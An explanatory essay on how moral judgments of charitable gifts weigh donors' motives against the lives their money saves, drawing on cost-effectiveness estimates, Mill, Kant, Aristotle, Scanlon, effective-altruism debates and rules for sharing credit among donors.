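# Why moral judgments of philanthropy often discount the lives it saves, and what cost-effectiveness reasoning says

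## Judging a gift by its motive, its associations or its results

People judge charitable gifts and their donors on different grounds, including the donor's motives, how much the donor gave up, where the money came from, the company the donor keeps, and what the gift achieved. These grounds often agree, but they conflict most sharply when a gift saves lives, because a vain or disgraced donor's money buys the same medicine as a kind donor's. People who compare charities by their results often complain that observers praise or condemn the donor and give little weight to how many people would have died without the money. Whether this complaint is fair depends largely on what the observers were judging.

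Two hypothetical donors give to a malaria charity that prevents one death for every $5,000 it receives. One gives $1 million because he wants publicity. The other gives $500 because she has read about children dying of malaria and feels for them. His gift saves about 200 people, and hers has a one-in-ten chance of saving one.

The $5,000 is a round, illustrative figure, but a realistic one. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, mostly children under five in sub-Saharan Africa. GiveWell, an American organisation that researches how much good charities do, estimates in *Our Top Charities* that the money it directed to one programme of preventive malaria medicine in 2022–2024 saved a life for about $4,000 on average. The estimate comes from a model because nobody can directly count the deaths a programme prevents.

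### What the two gifts achieve

The 200 people are counterfactual lives saved, meaning people who live but would have died without the donor's gift. The comparison is with what would have happened otherwise, which is easy to confuse with how things stood before the gift. *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, a short piece by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a bystander at an accident who pushes the paramedics aside and performs CPR. The injured person comes round, and the bystander appears to have saved a life. But the paramedics would have revived the patient without the permanent spinal damage that the bystander's poor technique caused, so the bystander saved no one and left the patient worse off.

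The same can be true of money. 80,000 Hours argues that a fundraiser who brings in £1,000 that the public would otherwise have given to another charity has done good only if the new recipient makes better use of it. So the figures for the two invented donors depend on the assumptions that nobody else would have paid for the medicine and that both donors would otherwise have spent the money on themselves. If a government would otherwise have funded the same programme, then even with the same number of children taking the tablets, the $1 million might have saved far fewer than 200 people.

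Cost-effectiveness is the good achieved per unit of money, and for health charities researchers often express it as dollars per life saved. It varies widely. *The Psychology of (In)Effective Altruism* (Caviola, Schubert and Greene) notes that about $100 can save someone in a poor country from trachoma, a disease that causes blindness, while training a guide dog for a blind person in a rich country costs $50,000. At those prices, $1 million would pay for 20 guide dogs or protect 10,000 people from trachoma. A donor can therefore do more good by giving more or by choosing a more cost-effective charity, and people sometimes confuse the two. *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind* (Schubert and Caviola, 2024) defines effectiveness as the lives saved, or other good done, with a given amount of resources. By that definition, the woman's $500 was as effective as the man's $1 million because both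 donors chose the same charity, even though he gave 2,000 times as much.

The expected value of an act is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Her gift has a one-in-ten chance of saving a life, so its expected value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0, or a tenth of a life. Small gifts offer a chance of saving a life, rather than a certainty, because prevention has to cover many people to save one. GiveWell put the cost of protecting one child with the medicine at about $7, so $500 covers some seventy children, nearly all of whom would have survived the season without it. Perhaps one of them would have died, but nobody will ever find out. A gamble can also have a higher expected value than a sure thing. As Caviola and colleagues point out, a charity with a 10 per cent chance of saving 100 people can expect to save ten times as many as a charity that saves one person for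 certain.

The man's 200 is also an expected number. If the deaths his gift prevents are independent of each other, chance alone would usually put the actual number between about 170 and 230. An error in the $5,000 estimate could change the number much more. If the real cost were $10,000 per life, his gift would save about 100 people and hers would have a one-in-twenty chance of saving one. The ratio would still be 2,000 to one, so doubts about the estimate are no reason to rank her gift above his.

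Effective altruism relies on this kind of reasoning. It is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find how given resources can help others most, and then acting on the answer. Seventeen people involved in the new Centre for Effective Altruism, including the philosopher William MacAskill, chose the name in December 2011. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) stresses that it is a project and makes no claim about anyone's duties, including how much a person must give. It also leaves room for side constraints, which are limits, such as other people's rights, that nobody may cross merely to bring about a better result. On both points it differs from utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is whichever one produces the most well-being. The definition doesn't settle who deserves praise, so a person can use dollars per life saved to pick a charity and still think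 that compassion is what makes a donor good.

### Four questions about one gift

"Was that a good thing to do?" can mean at least four things, and the two donors get different answers to them.

Judged by results, his gift was far better than hers. Singer takes this view in *Blatant benevolence*, a newspaper column about donors who want their names on buildings. He asks why anyone should care so much about the purity of the motive, provided that the money went to a good cause. He does object to a lavish new concert hall with a name on its façade, but his objection is to building the hall while thousands of poor children die needlessly every day. It seems reasonable to hold that a kind motive is good in itself, so that the woman's gift adds something to the world that the man's lacks, but it is much harder to believe that this addition is worth 200 lives.

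Whether a gift was the right act depends on the alternatives and on any rules that bind the donor, so a gift can do a great deal of good and still be wrong. On the strictest consequentialist view, an act is right only if nothing else the agent could have done would have done more good. A man who gave $1 million and saved 200 people would then have acted wrongly if he could easily have given $10 million. Most people find that too severe, but many of them would still say he acted wrongly if he had taken the million from a pension fund, because the money was not his to give. A donor's record and associations can affect whether the act was right, but only if they have some connection with the gift, as the theft does. An old friendship with a criminal that played no part in the gift is relevant at most to the donor's character.

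Rightness also raises the problem of luck. *Consequentialism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus crashes in a freak accident and the teenager dies. If actual consequences decide the matter, Alice acted wrongly. Some consequentialists accept this but add that she deserves no blame, since she meant well and could not have foreseen the crash. This combination is called "blameless wrongdoing". Others judge an act by the consequences the agent foresaw or could reasonably have foreseen, so they think Alice did nothing wrong. The case of the $500 donor supports the second view. Her gift has only a one in ten chance of saving a life, and because nobody can observe whether it did, nobody could judge her by the actual result. For practical purposes, then, it makes sense to judge donors by the lives they could expect to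 save.

Asking whether the donor is admirable moves from act evaluation, which judges whether something was right or good to do, to agent evaluation, which judges a person's character or how much praise or blame the person deserves. The woman compares better on this question. Compassion would probably lead her to help when nobody was watching, whereas the man would have satisfied his wish for attention just as well by funding a concert hall. Her $500 may also have been a week's wages, while he may not have noticed the loss of his million. Still, a single gift is weak evidence of anyone's character, and real donors usually have mixed motives.

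Some philosophers do not separate acts from agents so sharply. According to course notes from Pomona College, Barbara Herman argues against what she calls the "acts-not-motives" view, which holds that motives matter when we judge people but not when we judge what they do. Herman thinks that intentions usually help determine whether an action is right, and that we have an obligation to have good motives. If she is right, the man's vanity could count against his gift as well as against him, but it would not change how many people are alive because of the gift.

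Praising a donor in public is a separate act from the gift, performed by someone else and with its own consequences. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw that praise can therefore depend much less on merit. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he holds that a utilitarian can reasonably praise conduct that does more for general happiness than an average person would do in the same circumstances, and can praise a motive when the world would gain from having more of it. A utilitarian may also admire a motive but disapprove of the conduct it led to, as when someone gives tenderly and generously to a useless charity.

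By this reasoning, praising the man may do more good than praising the woman, which is slightly uncomfortable. He wants applause, so applause may bring another million, and 200 lives are worth a few kind words, which one can offer without admiring him. The woman would have given anyway, so praising her may do little to change what she does next, though it may hold her up as an example. Singer adds that publicity itself can do good, because people give more when they believe that others give. A donor who gives openly may therefore do more good than one who follows Jesus's advice to give alms in private. But public honour can also lend a donor a respectability that he then uses to do harm, and a charity that offers such honour should take that harm into account.

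### Three ways of discounting lives

Someone who hears about the million-dollar gift and says only that the donor is a show-off has left the 200 people out of their judgment. This can happen in three quite different ways.

The simplest explanation for discounting the lives a gift saves is inattention. The observer doesn't notice the number, or notices it without feeling how large it is. Psychologists use the term scope neglect for concern that doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people at stake. As Caviola and colleagues remark, few people would say that the hundredth life one can save is worth less than the first, yet people's motivation to help increases less with each additional life. An observer who is trying to judge how much good a gift did is therefore making an error by their own standards, and pointing out the number should correct it. Missing the number may be harmless if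 the observer was only describing the donor's temperament.

Observers may also count the 200 lives in the donor's favour but decide that his bad motive outweighs them. In an extreme form of this, the tainted-altruism effect, observers rate someone who does good for selfish reasons below someone who acts selfishly and does no good at all. Whether outweighing is a mistake depends on whether the observer is judging the gift or the man, and one way to find out is to ask whether he should have kept his money. An observer who says yes would rather let 200 people die than let a vain man get good press, and few people would defend that view once it was stated openly. An observer who says no accepts that the gift was worth making, and was evidently judging the man. Someone might instead say yes because they think honouring this donor will lead to more deaths later than his gift prevents now. That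 is a reasonable argument, but it is about consequences and needs its own evidence.

The remaining possibility is that the observer knows the number of lives saved and feels its weight, but excludes it from this particular judgment on principle. Sidgwick describes the disagreement behind this. A person who values conduct by its effects on happiness will rank effective public beneficence above the purest private virtue. The opposing "intuitionist", who thinks that we can recognise virtue directly without measuring its results, commonly holds that a small act can display it as fully as a large one. The intuitionist's position is sensible when the subject is character. The woman had $500 to spare and the man had a million, and that difference may come down to inheritance or luck in business. Judging their characters by the number of lives they saved would mostly measure how much money they had.

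We can learn a good deal about a donor's character from her interest in how many lives she saves, even if we learn little from the number itself. If she cares about the children, she has a reason to care whether the charity's medicine works, so her compassion is incomplete if she never wonders about it.

An observer who condemns a gift may think the objections to it outweigh the lives it saved, may exclude those lives as irrelevant, or may simply overlook them. These responses are hard to tell apart in practice because all three can produce the same contempt. One test is to suppose that the gift had saved 20,000 people. Someone who was weighing the lives against the objections should soften at least a little. Someone who was excluding the number should not change their view, but should be able to explain why the number is irrelevant before hearing how large it is. A person who neither softens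 nor has a reason to offer probably overlooked the lives. A more serious error is to exclude the number for a good reason when judging the donor, and then to conclude, still without considering it, that the charity should have refused his money.

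## What ethical theories say about motives and results

Few, if any, major moral philosophers would have told the vain donor to keep his $1 million. Philosophers disagree about how much credit he earns by giving it, and whether his reason for giving can ever count against the gift itself.

### Right acts done for poor reasons

In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill argues that a man who saves someone from drowning does what is morally right, whether he acts from duty or in the hope of a reward. His motive matters a good deal to his worth as a person but has no bearing on the morality of the rescue. The same reasoning applies to a donor who gives for publicity. Mill also thinks a good motive cannot make a wrong act right. A man who betrays a friend's trust commits a crime, even if he does it to help another friend to whom he owes more.

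J. Llewellyn Davies, a clergyman, objected with the case of a tyrant whose enemy jumps into the sea to escape him. The tyrant rescues the man in order to torture him, and Davies argued that the motive surely matters in such a case. Mill replied in a footnote that Davies had confused motive with intention. The intention is what the agent wills to do, and the motive is the feeling that makes him will it. The tyrant intends to torture the man, and the rescue is only the first step, so his act differs from an ordinary rescue and is far worse than leaving the man to drown. For Mill, a motive that makes no difference to the act does not affect its morality, although it can greatly affect our opinion of the agent, especially if it points to a lasting disposition.

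Mill's distinction gives a workable test for donors. The vain man intends to buy malaria medicine and to have people hear about it, and neither is harmful. Suppose instead that he runs a fraudulent investment fund and gives the million so that the charity's trustees will vouch for him to new victims. The gift is then the first step in defrauding them, and Mill would judge the gift and the fraud together. This case still differs from the tyrant's, because the drowning man gains nothing from his rescue. The children who get the medicine are still alive when the fraud comes out, so a utilitarian would have to weigh their lives against the investors' losses.

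Mill calls it noble to give up one's own happiness for other people's, but he considers a sacrifice wasted if it doesn't increase total happiness. He admires people who make sacrifices for the sake of sacrifice no more than he admires an ascetic on a pillar. On that view, a week's wages given to a useless charity are wasted, though Mill could still admire the donor for what she was trying to do.

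Immanuel Kant holds that a right act has moral worth, meaning that the agent earns credit for it, only if the agent does it because it is a duty. His example is a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fixed price, so that a child can buy from him as safely as anyone else, but who does so because honesty is good for trade. Kant has no complaint about how the shopkeeper treats his customers and denies only that his honesty has moral worth.

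Kant writes that some people are so sympathetic by temperament that they enjoy spreading joy, with no vanity or self-interest behind it. He finds their help proper and amiable but puts it on a level with other inclinations, such as the love of honour, which deserves "praise and encouragement, but not esteem" when it happens to benefit the public. Kant is therefore comparing people much like the $1 million donor, who wanted honour, and the $500 donor, who felt for the children, and he judges them equally because in both cases it was luck that the feeling led to a good act. He reserves his esteem for a philanthropist whose own sorrows have deadened his sympathy, but who makes himself help because he ought to.

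Most readers find this harsh. On a gentler reading, Kant has nothing against sympathy but is looking for a motive that leads to right action by more than luck. On either reading, results have no bearing on moral worth. Kant argues that other causes could have produced an act's effects, including other people's happiness, without any rational being willing them, so the special value of a good will can't lie in those effects. This is one of the clearest principled reasons for leaving the 200 lives out of a judgment of the donor. It doesn't justify leaving them out when deciding whether he should give, and it doesn't excuse carelessness. Kant describes a good will as one that summons every means in its power, and a donor who never asks whether the medicine works has not done that.

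Kant also doubted that anyone could see motives well enough to judge people by them. He thought experience could never establish that even one act had been done purely from duty, since the strictest self-examination may miss hidden self-interest. An observer who dismisses a donor as a show-off because of a press release claims to know more about the donor's motives than Kant thought the donor could know. The same doubt applies to an observer who is sure that compassion moved the woman.

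In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle treats generosity as a matter of character. The generous man gives to the right people, in the right amounts and at the right time, and he does it without pain and for the sake of what is noble. Someone who gives for another reason is not generous. Generosity also depends on the giver's means, so a person who gives less can be the more generous of two donors. The woman with $500 therefore has a better claim to generosity than the man with $1 million.

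Aristotle has a separate virtue for very large gifts, magnificence, which only people with money can have. The matching vice is vulgarity. The vulgar man spends to show off his wealth, gives his club a dinner fit for a wedding, and spends too little where he ought to spend a lot. The vain donor has the same motive but spends his money on something much better. Aristotle is quite mild about vulgarity, since it harms nobody else and isn't very unseemly. He also gives results some weight in judging character. He thinks the prodigal, who gives away too much too carelessly, is much better than the miser, partly because the prodigal benefits many people while the miser benefits no one, not even himself. By that comparison, a vain donor should rank well above a rich man who gives nothing. Aristotle is stricter about where the money came from, and holds that people who take from any source in order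 to give are not generous at all.

Aristotle would probably have looked down on counting dollars per life. His magnificent man asks how to make the result as beautiful as possible, not how to get it cheaply, because "nice calculation is a niggardly thing". That may be good advice for someone paying for a temple, but a lower price for malaria tablets means that more children get them, and it is difficult to give the right amounts to the right people without arithmetic.

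### Whether a bad reason can make a gift wrong

Many people believe that an intention can sometimes make an otherwise permissible act wrong. The strongest support for this belief comes from the ethics of war. It may be permissible for a commander to bomb a munitions factory even though the bombing will kill some civilians nearby, but it is wrong to kill the same number of civilians to break the enemy's morale. The traditional explanation, called the doctrine of double effect, is that the commander intends the deaths in the second case but only foresees them in the first.

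The American philosopher Thomas Scanlon rejects this explanation in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*. Suppose a commander describes a planned raid on a factory to the prime minister, gives the expected deaths, and asks whether it would be permissible. It would be odd for the prime minister to reply that it depends on the commander's intention. Scanlon's own explanation is that destroying a factory can justify deadly force in war, but terrifying civilians cannot. A commander who bombs to terrify civilians reasons badly and can be criticised for it, but his reasoning isn't what makes the raid wrong. Similarly, if someone breaks a promise out of greed, the act is wrong because of the promise, and the greed is a fault in how the person decided.

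Scanlon uses a medical case from Judith Jarvis Thomson that is closer to charity. A dying patient in great pain wants a drug that will relieve the pain and end his life. If giving the drug is otherwise permissible, it is still permissible when the doctor dislikes the patient and enjoys giving it. The patient should not have to wait for a doctor with better intentions to come on duty. A child in a district with malaria has at least as strong a claim not to have to wait for a more sincere philanthropist.

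In his later book *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon (2008) says that the agent's reason does affect an act's "meaning", which is the significance, for the agent and for others, of the agent's willingness to do it for that reason. Gibbard's review of the book, *Shoulds and Shouldn’ts*, illustrates the point with a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture solely for the good publicity. The tyrant is morally required to spare the man, and he does, though not for the reasons that make it a requirement. *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (Lillehammer 2010) reports Scanlon's own example of a Mafioso who now and then pays for his restaurant meal because he feels like showing off. He shows the owner no respect, but he pays what he owes, and he need do nothing more for his act to be permissible.

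Scanlon argues that blame responds to the meaning of what someone does, which depends on their reasons. To blame someone is to conclude that those reasons reveal an attitude that damages their relations with others, and to adjust one's own attitude towards them accordingly. For example, a friendship might become an arrangement of mutual convenience. A malaria charity could treat the vain donor similarly, by accepting his cheque and thanking him for the money without assuming that he cares about the cause.

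Intentions can still affect permissibility indirectly. They help predict what someone will do next, which matters if a donor is buying influence that he means to misuse. They also matter when people deal with each other on the basis of assumed motives. Scanlon gives the example of a man who listens to a distraught friend's troubles while privately planning to turn them into a comic novel. He wrongs the friend by letting them go on confiding under a false impression. A donor who openly asks for his name on the clinic wall misleads nobody, but one who feigns devotion to sick children to get onto the charity's board may well wrong the charity, even if his money does as much good as anyone else's.

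Lillehammer thinks the permissibility of some acts can't be separated from their meaning. He imagines telling your friends, in front of you, that the judges of a talent competition threw you out in the preliminary round, purely to humiliate you. The story is true and would have come out anyway. Telling it still seems wrong because of the intention, which is part of what makes it an act of humiliation. Scanlon could answer that the deeper wrong is taking advantage of someone's vulnerability, but Lillehammer sees no need for a deeper explanation. According to its abstract, *Intentions and Moral Permissibility* (2012) also defends the view that intentions can make an act wrong, and argues that confounding factors spoil the cases that Thomson, Scanlon and Frances Kamm use against it.

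These objections may well succeed against Scanlon's general claim, but they give little reason to think that the vain donor acts wrongly. Some gifts do humiliate, as when someone throws coins on the ground to make a beggar scramble for them. But a donor's wish for publicity doesn't turn the delivery of malaria tablets into an insult to children who will never hear the donor's name. Even if an intention can sometimes make an act wrong, other things being equal, a critic would still need to show that vanity is that sort of intention and that saving 200 lives doesn't outweigh it.

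### Motives judged by their effects

*Consequentialism, Moral Motivation and the Deontic Relevance of Motives* surveys consequentialists' views and finds they have mostly agreed that motives don't affect whether an act is right. But motives have consequences too, so a consequentialist can evaluate them in their own right. In *Motive Utilitarianism*, Adams (1976) examined a theory that counts one pattern of motivation as morally better than another if it has greater utility. By motives he meant mainly wants and desires that tend to lead to actions.

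Adams argued that the motives that do the most good overall can still lead someone to act wrongly. In his example, Jack is visiting Chartres cathedral for the first time and is enthralled by it. He stays much longer than he planned and studies even the later sculpture on the choir screen, which he enjoys less and won't remember well. The delay will cause him more trouble than this last stretch is worth, so by act-utilitarian standards he should have left. But he would have enjoyed the whole visit less if he had kept checking whether each further minute was worth it, so the enthusiasm that made him stay too long still did the most good overall.

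Motive utilitarianism has no fixed ranking of compassion over vanity in donors. Suppose two equally rich men each live by one motive for ten years. The first loves applause and gives away $1 million every year, with three of the ten gifts going to malaria and seven to buildings. The second is compassionate and gives $250,000 to malaria every year. At $5,000 per life, the vain man saves about 600 people and the compassionate man about 500. If their motives had no other effects, vanity would rank higher. But the evaluation has to include all the effects of a motive, and a man who lives for applause may also neglect his family or cut corners in his business. A motive utilitarian can therefore conclude little from a single gift, whether admirable or contemptible.

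In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes Clare, who can either give her child some benefit or give a much greater benefit to an unfortunate stranger. She chooses her child out of love. If the right act is always the one with the best outcome, Clare acts wrongly. But she acts from a love that it would be wrong for her to lose, because the world would be worse if parents stopped loving their children in this way. Parfit calls this blameless wrongdoing. Clare's excuse differs from Alice's because Clare knows that the stranger loses more than her child gains, while Alice could not have foreseen the death that her bus ticket led to.

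A woman who gives to the small hospice that nursed her mother, when the same money could have saved several children from malaria, might have Clare's excuse if her loyalty does more good over her life than whatever motive would replace it. The vain man who builds a concert hall would have to show the same of his vanity. That seems much harder, though the ten-year comparison suggests it isn't hopeless.

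### What it is useful to praise

Sidgwick argues in *The Methods of Ethics* that a utilitarian deciding what to praise should consider primarily "not the usefulness of the quality, but the usefulness of the praise". Self-love and resentment, for example, may be necessary to society, but people already have plenty of both, so there is no point in encouraging more. On this view, people should praise useful qualities that would be in short supply without it.

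On this view, a vain donor should be praised for the gift and the choice of charity. The desire for applause needs no praise because it is common, but few rich people spend $1 million on preventing malaria, and few people check what a charity achieves before giving to it. Kant's "praise and encouragement, but not esteem" leads to nearly the same practice, although Sidgwick bases praise on its effects and Kant on what the donor deserves.

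The same reasoning can count against praising a thoroughly good person. A man who gives away nine-tenths of a modest salary may deserve the highest admiration, but if publicity about him leads ordinary people to conclude that charity is for saints, it would be better to publicise someone who gives a tenth. Similarly, publicly praising a kind woman who raises money for a charity that does nothing useful encourages others to copy her choice of charity as well as her kindness.

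Praise used in this way can look manipulative, and it may stop working once people see through it, because donors will value admiration less if they realise it is meant to influence them. Sidgwick accepted some secrecy here, since he thought it could be right to do in private what it would be wrong to recommend openly. Praise for charity seldom requires such secrecy. Someone who says "This gift will probably save about 200 lives" can praise the donor truthfully without judging the donor's motives.

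### What effectiveness asks of a donor

Writers on effective giving ask very little about motives. Crisp and Pummer (2020), in *Effective Justice*, try to state the smallest set of philosophical claims that would support effective altruism's main recommendation. They arrive at three:

- You have a reason to benefit all others, whatever their race or gender and whether or not they have any special relation to you.
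- The more an act would benefit people, the stronger your reason to do it, so if all else is equal you have the strongest reason to do whatever benefits them most.
- These reasons at least sometimes outweigh all the others.

All three concern the reasons there are for acting, and none requires the donor to be moved by those reasons. The vain man does what he has strong reason to do, but he does it for a different reason. Crisp and Pummer add that their claims are compatible with rights, moral constraints, and the freedom to keep some of one's money.

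The word "altruist" might seem to require good motives as well as good results. Someone who gives only for publicity isn't pursuing effective altruism as MacAskill defines it, even if he makes exactly the gift that effective altruists would recommend. Singer applies the term loosely. He has called Bill Gates and Warren Buffett the greatest effective altruists in human history, judging them by what their money does and how carefully they spend it.

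These writers care more about whether a donor's feelings distort the choice of charity. According to Crisp and Pummer, MacAskill has called it "arbitrary" and "unfair" to give to a less effective charity because of a personal connection. Crisp and Pummer's own minimal view allows that such a connection could justify doing less good. Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, comes nearest to criticising a motive when he discusses people who would rather help directly than earn money and give it away. He thinks that preferring to be close to the action, even when the beneficiaries do worse as a result, is self-indulgence and not really altruism.

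Chappell also separates guidance from censure. Some acts that go beyond duty are better than others. A donor who chooses a worse one makes a kind of practical mistake, but other people have no standing to rebuke her for it, and she may still be entirely praiseworthy. He allows that some philanthropy is so wasteful that criticism could be warranted, but he generally thinks it unreasonable to criticise someone for supporting an excellent cause rather than the best one. On this view, saying that one charity saves more lives per dollar is not an accusation against people who give to another.

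### Crary's objection

In *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, Alice Crary rejects the idea that there is a single quantity called "the most good" for donors to maximise. She holds that values are part of the social world and that only people with a developed sensitivity to them can recognise them, so nobody can do so from a detached, neutral standpoint. On her view, right action is a just response to the circumstances, which may mean improving people's well-being or doing something else, such as giving people what they are owed. Following the philosopher Philippa Foot, Crary treats benevolence as one end within morality, not as an outside standard for judging the rest. When justice calls for something other than helping as much as possible, she thinks it is a mistake to say that acting justly produced a morally worse result.

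She also objects on practical grounds that effective altruists' methods favour simple interventions with measurable short-term effects over attempts to change the institutions that cause the suffering. In her view, the movement owes much of its success to fitting in with those institutions, for instance by encouraging people to take high-paying jobs in finance and give the money away. She calls this "moral corruption". The wider political case against large private giving does not depend on her theory of value.

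Crisp and Pummer wrote before Crary's article, but they offer a reply to the charge of incoherence. By "doing good" they mean benefiting others, a notion they point out even sceptics about goodness in general, such as Foot, could accept. A donor doesn't need a view from nowhere to say that one gift benefits more people than another. Chappell answers the complaint about institutions with a dilemma. Either the total evidence suggests that working for systemic change is a better bet than buying malaria medicine, in which case effective altruism recommends it, or it doesn't, in which case critics have no grounds for preferring systemic change. Rough historical evidence counts, so the lack of a controlled trial doesn't rule out systemic change.

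Chappell's argument is very strong when the alternatives serve the same end. A chief executive of Oxfam GB said that working only where schooling is cheap would abandon children in places such as South Sudan. Chappell replies that if the same money could educate 100 children there or 1,000 in Bangladesh, choosing South Sudan abandons 900 more children. Nothing in Crary's account of moral sensitivity makes those 900 matter less. But the argument is weaker when the ends differ, because calling one option a "better bet" requires a common scale for, say, lives saved and wrongs put right, and Crary denies that there is one. Chappell answers that one can first meet special obligations of justice and then help others as effectively as possible. That is a reasonable compromise, but it leaves open how much justice requires.

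He also argues that the critics themselves do practical harm. If a critic persuades one person not to give $50,000 a year to GiveWell's top charities, he says, about ten people a year will die who would have lived. He adds that opponents of effective altruism have very likely caused the deaths of many children. The arithmetic is reasonable, but the conclusion depends on how many donors have stopped giving because of such criticism, and he offers no evidence on that. The dispute matters little to the case of the vain donor. Crary accepts that it is often right to act for other people's welfare, and she gives no reason to think that a man choosing between a malaria charity and a concert hall should choose the hall.

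### Saving one when you could save two

Joe Horton's *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017) poses a puzzle for Chappell's reluctance to censure inefficient donors. A building is about to collapse on two children. You can stay where you are, unhurt, and both children will die. You can save only one, but the falling masonry will crush your arms. Or you can save both and suffer the same injury.

Most people accept that you may stay where you are, because losing your arms is too great a sacrifice to require. Most people also think it would be wrong to save only one child, because you would be leaving the other to die when you could have saved her at no further sacrifice. But if saving nobody is permissible and saving one is wrong, it seems to follow that you ought to save nobody rather than save one. That can't be right, since saving nobody is worse for one child and better for neither. In the tainted-altruism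 effect, people similarly judge doing some good to be worse than doing none.

One response is to deny that saving only one child is wrong. Saving one would then be heroic, but less heroic than saving both, which is roughly how Chappell treats a donor who supports a good cause that isn't the best. This view is comfortable for donors but hard to accept in the building case, where the rescuer has no reason to leave the second child. Another response is that the rescuer is obliged to sacrifice their arms, but then people who could give to malaria charities would be obliged to give up nearly everything.

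A better way out is to question the last step, which assumes that a permissible act is always a better choice than a wrong one.­

"Wrong" here may mean only that the act lacks a justification it needs. Saving only one child requires a justification for leaving the other, and there is none, whereas the loss of your arms justifies staying put. It doesn't follow that staying put is better than saving one child, or that anyone should urge you to do it.

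Horton's own solution depends on what you are willing to do. The loss of your arms justifies saving neither child only if you are unwilling to lose them. If you are willing to lose them to save one child, you no longer have that justification, so you ought to save both, and saving neither would also be wrong. This avoids the conclusion that a person who is ready to make the sacrifice should save neither child.

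A choice between two charities has the same structure when giving to either would cost the donor the same. Suppose the man with $1 million is choosing between the malaria charity, which would save about 200 people, and another health charity that would save two. It may be permissible for him to keep the money, but if he is willing to give it away, Horton's reasoning implies that he ought to give it to the malaria charity. Theron Pummer had similarly argued in *Whether and Where to Give* (2016) that it can be wrong to give to the less effective of two charities even when it would not have been wrong to give nothing. As Chappell notes, the difference is that giving more costs the donor more, which is a natural excuse for not doing it, while sending the same sum to a much worse charity looks like a gratuitous failure.

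Saving two lives is better than saving none, so the argument doesn't imply that an inefficient donor should have kept the money, or that she is a worse person than someone who never gives. It supports telling her about the better charity before she gives, but it doesn't justify sneering at her afterwards.

It also applies less clearly to real donors than to the example of the collapsing building. A donor has to find out which charity is better, the estimates may be wrong, and a widower who gives to cancer research in his wife's memory would lose something by switching. These difficulties are real, but they would have to be large to justify saving two lives instead of 200.

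The vain donor may have a better excuse than the widower. If he gives $1 million for a concert hall because the applause is worth about that much to him, the gift leaves him hardly worse off, whereas an unnoticed gift of the same size to a malaria charity would leave him $1 million worse off. He has never shown that he is willing to make that sacrifice, so Horton's argument doesn't apply to him. He would lose this excuse if malaria donors got as much applause as people who fund concert halls.

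## Counting the lives a donor has saved when credit is shared

Horton compares a gift that saves 200 people with one that saves two, which assumes that a specific number of lives can be credited to each gift. That number is easy to work out when one donor pays for everything, but most donors pay only part of the cost.

In August 2026 Coefficient Giving, a funder that works with the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, announced its largest grant ever, $276 million for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* reported the same grant that month. Coefficient Giving is paying $212 million of it and GiveWell $64 million, and GiveWell estimates that the nets will prevent roughly 67,000 deaths.

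Each organisation can truthfully say that it is helping to prevent 67,000 deaths, but these are the same deaths, so the total is not 134,000. Splitting them in proportion to the money would credit Coefficient Giving with about 51,500 and GiveWell with about 15,500. That seems to give GiveWell too little credit, since it also investigated the grant, and it gives none to the people who will hand out the nets or the parents who will hang them over their children's beds.

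There are at least three ways to count the lives a donor has saved when others also contributed. One divides the total equally among all contributors. Another counts only the lives that would not have been saved without the donor, called counterfactual lives saved. A third, the Shapley value from game theory, averages the difference the donor would make over every order in which the contributors could have joined.

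### Parfit's miners

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) uses a series of rescue cases to show how easily this kind of counting goes wrong. In the First Rescue Mission, a hundred miners are trapped in a shaft with water rising. A lift will bring them up if four people stand on a platform to provide the weight. Three people are going, and you could be the fourth, but a fifth person will go if you don't. Elsewhere, ten other people will die unless you go and save them, which you can do alone.

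Saving the ten is clearly the better choice, because then all 110 people live. Dividing credit for the hundred miners equally among their rescuers gives the opposite answer. If you take the fourth place on the platform, your share is 25, which is more than ten. Parfit assumes all five people turn up, so your share is 20, still twice the credit for saving the ten. Yet your joining saves no extra miners, and the ten die.

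Parfit calls this way of counting the Share-of-the-Total View, and tries to repair it. Perhaps you might subtract from your share whatever your arrival takes from other people's. Without you, the other four would have had 25 each. With you, they have 20 each, which reduces their combined share by 20 and leaves you with a net credit of zero, the right answer for the miners.

The repaired rule fails in the Second Rescue Mission. A hundred people will die unless all four possible rescuers join, but you could instead save fifty others alone. Your share of the hundred is 25, and joining doesn't reduce anyone else's share, so the rule favours saving the fifty. Following it would save fifty fewer lives. To get the right answer, you must also count the 75 lives that your joining adds to the other three rescuers' shares. Each rescuer's credit is then 100, so the rule no longer divides credit. Parfit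 concludes that you should do whatever results in the most lives saved, however many other people helped.

The four rescuers now have credit for 400 lives, although only a hundred people were in danger. Each rescuer's credit is the number of people who would have died if that rescuer alone had stayed away. The rescue needed all four, so each gets credit for a hundred lives, and adding the credits together counts the same hundred people four times. A blog post, *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), gives the example of a debater who wins by two votes to one. The result would have changed if the debater or either of the judges in the majority had acted differently, so three people each made the difference to one victory.

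### Two donors and ten lives

The three rules are easiest to compare with two donors and a project that will save ten people. In one version, the project needs both gifts. In the other, either gift would pay for the whole project, so the second adds nothing.

Equal division credits each donor with five lives in both versions. The counterfactual rule credits each donor with ten when the project needs both gifts, because all ten people would die if either gift were missing. It credits each donor with zero when one gift is enough, because the other donor's money would have saved everyone.

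For the Shapley value, imagine the donors arriving one at a time. If v stands for the number of lives a group of donors would save, the value for donor A is

½ × [v(A) − v(nobody)] + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B)].

The first bracket is what A adds by giving first, and the second is what A adds by giving after B. When the project needs both gifts, A's credit is ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (10 − 0), or five lives. When either gift is enough, it is ½ × (10 − 0) + ½ × (10 − 10), which is also five. B gets the same credit as A in both cases.

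| Rule | The project needs both gifts | Either gift is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share | 5 each | 5 each |
| Counterfactual difference | 10 each | 0 each |
| Shapley value | 5 each | 5 each |

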